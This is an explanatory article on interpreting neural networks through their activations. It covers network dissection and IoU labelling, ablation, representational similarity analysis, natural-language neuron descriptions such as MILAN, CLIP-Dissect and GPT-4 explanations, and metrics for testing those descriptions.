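# Interpreting neural networks by their activations: network dissection, feature visualisation and representation similarity

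## What are activations, and what can be learned from them?

Activation-based interpretability is a family of methods for finding out what a trained neural network has learned. Activations are the values that the network's internal components take while it processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record the activations and look for patterns in them. They developed most of these methods on networks that classify images, and now use them on language models as well. Some researchers prefer to start from the weights, the numbers set during training, because activations show only what a network does on the inputs tested.

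### Weights, units and layers

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is well above zero. Training adjusts the weights (or parameters) until the network's outputs are good enough. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

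Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
output = h1 + h2
```

The weights into the first hidden unit are 1 and −1, the weights into the second are −1 and 1, and the output adds the two activations with a weight of 1 each. For the input (3, 1), the first hidden unit computes 3 − 1 and has an activation of 2. The second computes 1 − 3, which is negative, so its activation is 0. The output is 2. A few more inputs make it clear that the network computes the absolute difference between its two inputs:

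| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (7, 5) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that x1 is larger than x2 in every available input, as in the top two rows. The second hidden unit then never fires, and its activations are all zero. A unit ten times as sensitive would give the same zeros, and so would a dead unit that can't fire on any input, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. The weights show which unit it is. They are −1 and 1, so the unit fires whenever x2 exceeds x1, and its activation equals the difference. Reading the weights is easy here because there are only six. Image classifiers have millions, too many to read this way, which is a large part of why people turned to activations.

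The activations of a layer can also serve as coordinates. In the small network, the input (3, 1) becomes the point (2, 0) in a plane whose axes are h1 and h2. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations, with one axis per neuron. The points for a set of inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, which researchers call the layer's representation of those inputs. The two middle columns of the table above are a representation of four inputs.

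The geometric picture is useful because a property of the input may not correspond to any single unit. Neither hidden unit above represents the signed difference x1 − x2 on its own, since each captures it in only half the cases. But h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2 for every input, so the layer represents the signed difference along a diagonal direction. The properties a network represents are called features, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction of this kind.

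### Channels and activation maps

Most of the early work used convolutional networks, which process an image by applying each filter, a small set of weights, at every position. The filter's output is a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The filter and its map together are called a channel. When researchers speak of a "unit" in a convolutional network, they usually mean a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* uses "neuron" only for a channel at a single position.

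*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines a network whose first convolutional layer has 96 channels, each with a map of 55 by 55 positions, and whose fifth has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13. One photograph produces 43,264 activations in the fifth layer alone. The maps grow coarser with depth, and each position depends on a larger part of the photograph. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow the convolutional layers, and each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and produces one number.

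That architecture is AlexNet, from 2012, which appears often in this literature, as do its successors VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared. Two collections of labelled photographs are just as important. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes. Places has images of scenes. One version contains 2.4 million images in 205 categories, such as kitchen, living room and coast, and a later version contains 1.6 million in 365 categories. A network trained on Places gets labels for rooms and landscapes but never for objects such as lamps or beds, so a unit that responds to lamps developed without anyone training the network to recognise them.

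### Three questions and where they came from

Researchers use network dissection to find which human concept a unit matches, feature visualisation to find which input activates it most, and similarity measures to find whether two layers, or two networks, represent the same inputs in similar ways. All of these methods have precedents, the oldest of which come from neuroscience.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from single cells in a visual area of the brain in 24 anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into the animals' eyes. They recorded several hundred cells and based their findings on 45, each of which they observed for two to nine hours. One cell fired strongly for a narrow vertical slit but not at all for the same slit turned horizontally. It also did not respond to a large spot covering its whole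 region of the visual field. By probing that region with small lights, they found a strip where light excited the cell, with areas on either side where light suppressed it. The vertical slit made the cell fire because it fell on the strip and missed the areas beside it, where most of the horizontal slit fell. Robertson (2009), in an article marking the paper's 50th anniversary, credits the work with leading to a revolution in the understanding of visual processing and to a Nobel Prize in 1981.

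People later used much the same procedure on artificial networks, varying the input and recording one unit to find which inputs it responds to most strongly. The procedure already had the weakness of the two-unit example. Hubel and Wiesel noted that they may have missed many cells that stayed quiet in the absence of light.

One great advantage of an artificial network is that experimenters can apply calculus to it. For any unit and any image, a computer can work out how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the unit's activation. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used this to build an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, a technique they named activation maximisation. They started from random pixels, nudged all of them in the direction that raised the activation, rescaled the image so that the activation could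 not rise simply because the image grew brighter, and repeated until the activation stopped rising much. For a unit in the first layer, the resulting image is proportional to the unit's own weights, so it shows nothing more than displaying the weights as a picture would. The technique is useful in deeper layers, where this shortcut isn't available.

Erhan and colleagues used networks that were small by later standards, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit in the third layer. They cautioned that this might hold only for networks like theirs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the method's later use on larger unsupervised networks. *Feature Visualization*, which credits Erhan and colleagues with the core idea,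 used GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues looked for human concepts that units respond to. They trained an AlexNet-type network on Places and compared it with one trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most and showed them to paid online workers, who named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The Places network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet labels name objects.

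This may be because scenes consist of objects, so a network that has to tell bedrooms from bookshops could do well by finding beds and bookcases. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing pieces of a photograph one at a time, always choosing the piece whose removal least reduced the network's score for the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. The last version it got right still included the bed in 87% of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96% of bookshops. Three years later, network dissection replaced the paid workers with a collection of images in which people had already outlined the concepts. Bau and colleagues compare the method to the way neuroscientists study biological neurons, and note that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from the collection, even if the concept is clear to a person.

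Whole systems are hard to compare when their parts do not correspond, a problem neuroscientists met first. A brain scanner returns a value for each small block of tissue, and no block corresponds to a particular unit in a computational model. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues instead computed how different each system's responses were to each pair of stimuli, then compared the two tables of differences. Each table has one row and one column per stimulus, so its size does not depend on the number of units or blocks.

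The small network shows why this works. If a second copy has the two hidden units in the opposite order, it maps (3, 1) to (0, 2) instead of (2, 0). The copies therefore differ when compared unit by unit, but the distance between the points for any two inputs is the same in both. For (3, 1) and (1, 4), that distance is √13.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues applied the idea to brain scans from early visual cortex and from an area associated with faces, and related these to a range of computational models. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the idea also allows comparisons between stages of processing within one model, and between individuals or species. Machine-learning researchers have since used it heavily, sometimes without knowing its history. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) complain in *Getting Aligned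 on Representational Alignment* that the fields involved keep duplicating each other's work. They trace the underlying question back to John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever discover that two people see colours differently.

Little of this depends on images. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a unit in it has an activation at each token, much as a channel has one at each position in a photograph. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 existing methods for testing descriptions of units, in vision and language models, into one mathematical framework. It defines a "unit" as any single number that a network computes from its input, including a neuron, a channel, a direction in activation space, or an entry in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which is a model that rebuilds activations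 from a few such entries at a time. A good description, in this framework, approximates the function from input to activation, so it should let a person predict which inputs will make the unit fire.

### Firing for trees and being used for trees

A description of that kind can be accurate even when the unit has no effect on the network's output. Suppose we change the weight from the first hidden unit to the output from 1 to 0 in the same small network. The unit still has an activation of 2 for (3, 1), and still tracks the difference between the inputs whenever x1 is larger, but the output for (3, 1) is now 0 because nothing downstream uses the unit. Activations can show that a unit correlates with some property of the input, but finding out whether the unit has a causal role in what the network does requires intervening in the network.

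Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated units in a VGG-16 network trained on the 365 Places categories, meaning they forced the units' outputs to zero and changed nothing else. They tested how well the network could tell one category from all the others, a task on which guessing scores 50%. For ski resorts, the intact network scored 81.4%. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered the score, and network dissection matched the top four to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the score to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by less than four points. The pattern held across all 365 categories, and it is unlikely to be an accident of the ranking, because they ranked the units on training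 images and measured the damage on new ones.

Removing units can badly damage a network's recognition of one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Removing 20 units all but destroyed the recognition of ski resorts, but lowered accuracy over all 365 categories only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This helps explain an earlier result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports a finding that removing units selective for one class hurts overall accuracy no more than removing other units. That could suggest that the units people find easy to name are unimportant, but overall accuracy can hide their importance to a single class.

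Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors are not spurious. That seems right for the units, but the classifier experiment is weaker evidence for the labels, because zeroing a "snow" unit removes everything the unit carried, including whatever it responds to besides snow. Their experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches come closer to testing the labels. When they switched off 20 units that matched trees, more than half of the tree area vanished from the pictures, other objects stayed, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as the position of a window, but not in the sky.

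Like recording, ablation can miss what a unit does if the test inputs cover too narrow a range. For example, removing the second hidden unit from the small network changes none of the outputs when x1 is larger than x2 in every test input.

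## How does network dissection decide what a unit detects?

Network dissection scores a unit by how well its activation map outlines a concept in labelled photographs. A unit that fires on every part of every lamp and nowhere else would get a perfect score for "lamp". The method requires running the photographs through the network but no extra training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied it to more networks and training conditions in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version of the original paper.

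### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues wanted labels for everything from colours to whole scenes, so they merged five existing collections into one, which they called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"). It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories:

| Category | Where the labels come from | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
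| Scenes | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Parts of objects | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | Generated automatically | 11 | 59,250 |

The categories add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one of them.

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, Pascal-Part has the label "left front cat leg", and a black pixel with that label counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

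### From activation map to label

For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between the original positions with weighted averages of the nearest values.
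4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These are the unit's active pixels.
5. Compare the active pixels with the labelled pixels for each concept, and compute a score.
6. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, if the score is above 0.04.

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit whose activations are small overall isn't at a disadvantage. The threshold is strict enough that, of the 169 positions in a map from AlexNet's fifth layer, less than one is active per image on average. A selective unit will have most of its active positions in a small share of the images.

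The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together. If M is the set of active pixels in an image and L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

```
IoU = (sum over images of |M ∩ L|) / (sum over images of |M ∪ L|)
```

where the bars mean the number of pixels in the set. Because the sums run over the dataset before the division, a unit that also fires in images without lamps has a larger union and a lower score for "lamp". Some images have no labels of a given type, such as materials. The sums therefore include only images with at least one label in the concept's category, so a unit doesn't lose points for firing on wood in a photograph where nobody labelled the materials.

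Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. To summarise a layer, they count the different concepts that its units match and call this the number of unique detectors. Units that match the same concept count as one unique detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique of the idea that single units represent concepts, points out that as many as 37 units in the ResNet matched "airplane".

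### What a "lamp detector" is

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels across the dataset, lamps cover 3,000 pixels, and the two overlap on 300. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 300 = 3,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/3,700, or 0.08. That is twice the cut-off, so the unit counts as a lamp detector if no other concept scores higher. But 70% of its active area is not lamp, and it misses 90% of the lamp pixels.

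The label is still informative. If the 1,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, the dataset has 200,000 pixels and lamps cover 1.5% of them. A unit that fired on 1,000 random pixels would hit about 15 lamp pixels and have an IoU of 0.004, whereas this unit hits 300. "Lamp detector" therefore means that the unit's strongest activations fall on lamps far more often than chance, and that no other concept in Broden fits them better. The unit may still fire mainly for other things and miss most lamps. Showing that the network uses the unit to recognise lamps takes an experiment such as ablation.

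*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. The second objection seems too harsh, because two regions of equal size that share half their pixels have an IoU of only 0.33. If all 1,000 of the lamp unit's active pixels fell on lamps, its IoU would still be only 0.33, because lamps cover three times that area. For comparison, Bau and colleagues report a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects for a segmentation network, which is trained specifically to outline things in images.

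The complaint about the cut-off is harder to answer, because two regions of equal size pass it when they share 8% of their pixels. Zhou and colleagues reply, in effect, that the exact value matters little for comparisons, because changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. That supports saying that one network has more detectors than another, but not taking the number in any one network at face value.

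A unit with a low IoU can also be quite good at telling which images contain a concept. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a revised version of the method, with a segmentation network instead of hand-drawn outlines, 1,825 concepts, and a threshold that let through the top 1% of activations. They kept the 4% cut-off. One unit in a VGG-16 network trained on Places had an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes, close to the score of the imaginary lamp unit. When they used the unit's highest activation in each image to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes, they got a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A unit can do well on that test by firing anywhere on the plane, but it has to cover the plane to get a high IoU.

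### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues asked paid online workers to judge the labels given to units in an AlexNet trained on Places. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, together with a word or short phrase, and said whether it described most of those regions. Some labels came from network dissection and others from people in the earlier study of Places units, and the workers didn't know which were which.

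| Layer | Units that people could describe | Human descriptions judged accurate | Network dissection labels judged accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages exclude the units that people couldn't describe, which were about a quarter of those in conv5 and two fifths of those in conv1.

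Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the patterns that early units respond to. Textures were still a problem at conv5, the last layer, where workers accepted 75% of the object labels and 86% of the scene labels but only 39% of the texture labels, according to Zhou and colleagues. Sometimes the method and the people described the same pattern differently. For one unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" where the method chose "crosswalk", and for another they wrote "windows" where it chose "chequered".

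Workers only see images that strongly activate the unit, so they can't tell whether a unit labelled "lamp" stays inactive for some lamps. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires for dogs and cats. Both "pet" and "animal" fit every image that activates it, so a rater would accept either. The IoU is lower for "animal", because bears and flamingos are animals but don't activate the unit. Some of the 71% of labels that workers accepted could therefore be much too broad.

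### Comparing layers, networks and training

Early layers have more units for simple patterns and later layers have more for objects, as in the earlier study of Places units. Of the AlexNet units that people could describe, 36 of 57 in conv1 were colour units, and 114 of 194 in conv5 were object units. Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of every architecture they examined this way. The number of parts matched may peak slightly earlier than the number of objects. In the 2020 analysis of VGG-16, the last convolutional layer matched the most object classes (51), but the most parts were matched two layers earlier.

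Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of different architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. They took the ranking as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable, but warned that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first.

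Another of their experiments suggests that the number of units in a layer affects how many different concepts it detects. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in conv5 from 256 to 768. Accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, but the layer had many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

The training task affects which detectors appear. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 networks trained on self-supervised tasks, in which the right answers come from the images or video themselves rather than from labels. Examples are reordering shuffled pieces of an image, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, and colouring a grey photograph. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors compared with networks trained on labels. The colouring network had almost no colour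 detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour. The sound network had some detectors for people and cars, both of which make noise. A network trained to write captions for photographs had many object detectors.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that self-supervision is much weaker than labels at producing interpretable units, which was fair for the tasks available in 2017 but not for later ones. In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) dissected a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations and different photographs dissimilar ones. Without any labels, it had more detectors in total than the same architecture trained on all of ImageNet's labels. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend as they added labels, and was highest with labels for 10% of the images.

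Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet on Places under several training conditions. Three runs from different random starting weights reached about 50.0% accuracy and produced similar numbers of detectors. Leaving out dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

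They guess that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of activation space, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. They had seen a similar loss when they deliberately rotated a trained layer. But ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalisation, and they had the highest numbers of unique detectors, so the effect in AlexNet may not occur in other architectures.

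Labels can also change as training continues. For example, two units detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. Among the others, one dog unit became a horse unit, another became a cow unit, and a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 117 that changed, 47 kept responding to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to similar colours. A label like "white dog" may therefore make a unit sound more specific to an object than it is.

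### Concepts that the method misses

Network dissection can't find a concept that is missing from Broden, and Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. A unit can also be too specific for Broden's labels. One that fires only for the legs of wooden stools will cover so little of the area labelled "chair" that it may score below the cut-off. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which still uses the 0.04 cut-off, describes concept detectors that all scored below it, though many of them responded to a single concept.

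The opposite problem occurs when a unit responds to several things. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that fires for horses and dogs, and another that fires for white ellipsoids and jets. Network dissection gives each unit only its top label, so any other concept the unit detects is not counted. Dai and colleagues suggest this as one reason their unique detectors showed no clear trend.

Even when the concept is in the dataset, the choice of images can decide the label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a Places-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with the ADE images from Broden and once with the Pascal images. Sixty units got very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with the ADE images and a horse detector with the Pascal images. Unit 257 matched "tent" in ADE (IoU 0.042) and "bus"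 in Pascal (IoU 0.279).

A missing label can't fully explain the result for unit 257, because ADE has a label for buses and another unit matched it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two sets of images show different things. Dogs, for example, appear at a rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE. The threshold probably makes this worse, because it always marks the top 0.5% of positions as active. If the images contain few examples of what a unit responds to most, the active pixels have to fall on something else.

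Because of the threshold, the method also ignores 99.5% of a unit's activations and treats one just above the threshold the same as one ten times higher. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) lists this on/off treatment among the method's downsides. Zhou and colleagues chose a strict threshold because looser ones tend to produce labels for colours and textures. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" when the threshold was looser.

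Some of that shift is arithmetic. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of pixels on average. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels can't have an IoU above about 0.055 with a colour that common, however selective the unit is. If the threshold lets through 4% of activations, the limit rises to 0.44.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) argues that the size of the active region isn't enough to explain the shift, because a larger region also overlaps more with small concepts. It attributes the shift to units recognising different concepts at different levels of activation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports some causal evidence that the lower levels matter: masking lower activations changed a network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones. The labels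 for the trained network's lowest activations may still not be meaningful, because activations at every level in untrained networks with random weights got labels similar to those.

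## How are units described without a fixed list of concepts, and how are the descriptions tested?

Network dissection can give a unit only one label from a fixed list of concepts. Later methods relaxed both limits, first by combining labels into formulas and then by describing units in ordinary language. Descriptions in ordinary language are harder to check because there are no large sets of photographs in which people have outlined things such as "patches of grass near animals".

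### Formulas built from labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden's labelled images but joined the concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Like a single concept, a formula picks out a set of pixels in each image, so it can be scored by its IoU with the unit's active pixels.

Mu and Andreas used a beam search because there are too many formulas to try. The search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU, adds one more concept to each in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

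"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of concepts to describe the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The mean IoU, which measures the overlap between a unit's active regions and the regions that match its description, rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. Network dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula added baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, which raised the IoU to 0.17.

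Some of this increase was bound to happen. The search picks whichever formula fits the images best, and a higher limit still allows short formulas, so the best IoU can't fall. Mu and Andreas's inspection of 128 randomly chosen units is more convincing. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated things. Sometimes the images had something in common even though the words in the formula looked unrelated. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.

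They also examined a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Several units had learned crude shortcuts, such as firing for "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. In the image network, units with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was more accurate (correlation 0.31). In the sentence network the correlation was −0.60, probably because units that a short formula can describe are too simple for the task.

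Beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this, and also gives a faster beam search that first estimates each formula's IoU and skips those that can't make the top group. Longer formulas are harder for readers. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people asked to find listed concepts in photographs recognised 71.7% of them when given 8 concepts and 56.8% when given 32. The method still needs images with outlined concepts, as *CoSy* (2024) points out.

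### Captions and words

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a captioning model to describe units, and called the method MILAN. They collected the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, and highlighted the regions where the unit fired. Three people then described what each set of regions had in common. The captioning model learned from these descriptions to estimate how likely a person is to write description d for a set of regions E. A second model learned how common each description is overall. To describe a new unit, MILAN generates 50 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

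```
log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)
```

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 10% for these regions and 5% overall, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 8% and 0.01%. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.7 and −0.7, so the more specific description scores higher.

On four networks left out of training, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human ones on BERTScore, an automatic comparison of two texts. Network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25 and the formulas scored 0.01 to 0.03. This comparison favours MILAN, since a logical formula doesn't read like a caption. The people who wrote the human descriptions had again seen only strongly activating regions. MILAN's mistakes included calling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

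Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without human descriptions of units. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute how well each word on a list fits each image in a collection.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
3. Choose the word whose fit varies across the images most like the unit's activation.

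The list of concepts can be any text, and the paper used the 20,000 most common English words. The method doesn't require anyone to label images, and it took four minutes to describe every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, where the right description is the name of the class. They compared it with network dissection on 267 scene classes whose names are in Broden, using the same images and concepts for both methods. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% of the units and network dissection for 43.82%. Hidden units are harder to judge, but Oikarinen and Weng found the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen hidden units. The descriptions still depend on the word list. On an ImageNet network, replacing the 20,000 words with the class names raised the average similarity between description and class name from 0.79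 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Language models and agents

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of units in language models, based on pieces of text and the unit's activation at each token. A model that had the description but not the activations then predicted the activation at each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

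They did this for all 307,200 units in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised the description after seeing the unit's activations on them. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

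An agent can design such experiments itself. MAIA (2024) is a model that processes both images and text and writes code to investigate a unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives the instructions for a version of it. The agent can retrieve the images that activate the unit most, generate images from text, edit existing ones, and measure the unit's activation on any of them. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, for example, the agent can remove the dog or the grass and check which one the activation depends on. After 25 rounds, it has to give a description and a short label.

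Later papers extend this approach. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools, but uses a newer model and has more freedom to combine results from earlier experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to find sparse autoencoder features for a category, such as French text, and another to write and validate descriptions of them.

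### Precision, recall and top examples

One way to test a description is to treat it as a prediction that the unit fires on every input that fits it and on no others. There are then two kinds of error to measure:

```
precision = inputs that fit and make the unit fire / all inputs that fit
recall    = inputs that fit and make the unit fire / all inputs that make the unit fire
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
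```

A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a collection has 100,000 sentences, of which 1,000 contain "stop". The feature fires on 60 sentences with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and its 20 strongest activations are all on "don't stop".

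| Description | Sentences that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fit among the top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 20 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 | 20 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 20 |

All three descriptions get a perfect score if the test uses only the top 20 sentences. This test can't rule out the broad description because it includes no sentences where "stop" appears without activating the unit, or the narrow one because it leaves out the weaker activations for "won't stop".

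Adding random sentences helps little. Bills and colleagues' score used five texts with top activations and five random ones. A random sentence shows that the description is too broad only if it contains "stop" and the unit doesn't fire, which is true of 900 sentences in 100,000. The chance that at least one of five random sentences does so is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4%. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same argument about a unit that fires only for "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of their team, with finding a "don't stop" unit and first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

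### Sanity checks on the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics for scoring descriptions by deliberately making good descriptions worse. They started with labels showing which inputs fit the correct description. In the Missing Labels Test, they removed half of these labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they doubled the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate a description that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in simulations and on real vision and language networks.

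| Result | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Passed both tests | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Failed with extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top and random inputs |
| Failed with missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation, Spearman correlation on top and random inputs |
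| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

AUC measures how well one quantity ranks positive cases above negative ones, and AUPRC summarises precision across levels of recall. The inverse versions predict the concept from the activation instead of the activation from the concept. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the description, minus its average on those that don't.

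Most of the failures happened because units fire rarely. In the "stop" example, the description "stop" is wrong about 900 sentences in 100,000, so its accuracy is 99.1%. A description that fits no sentences is wrong about only 100, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on sentences where the unit fires and the accuracy on those where it doesn't, and it is still 99.5% for "stop".

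Whether a metric passes depends on the choice of inputs as well as the formula. Ordinary correlation passed both tests, but it failed the Extra Labels Test when half of the inputs were top examples and half were random. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, for units whose function they knew. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88 and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66, on a scale where random guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

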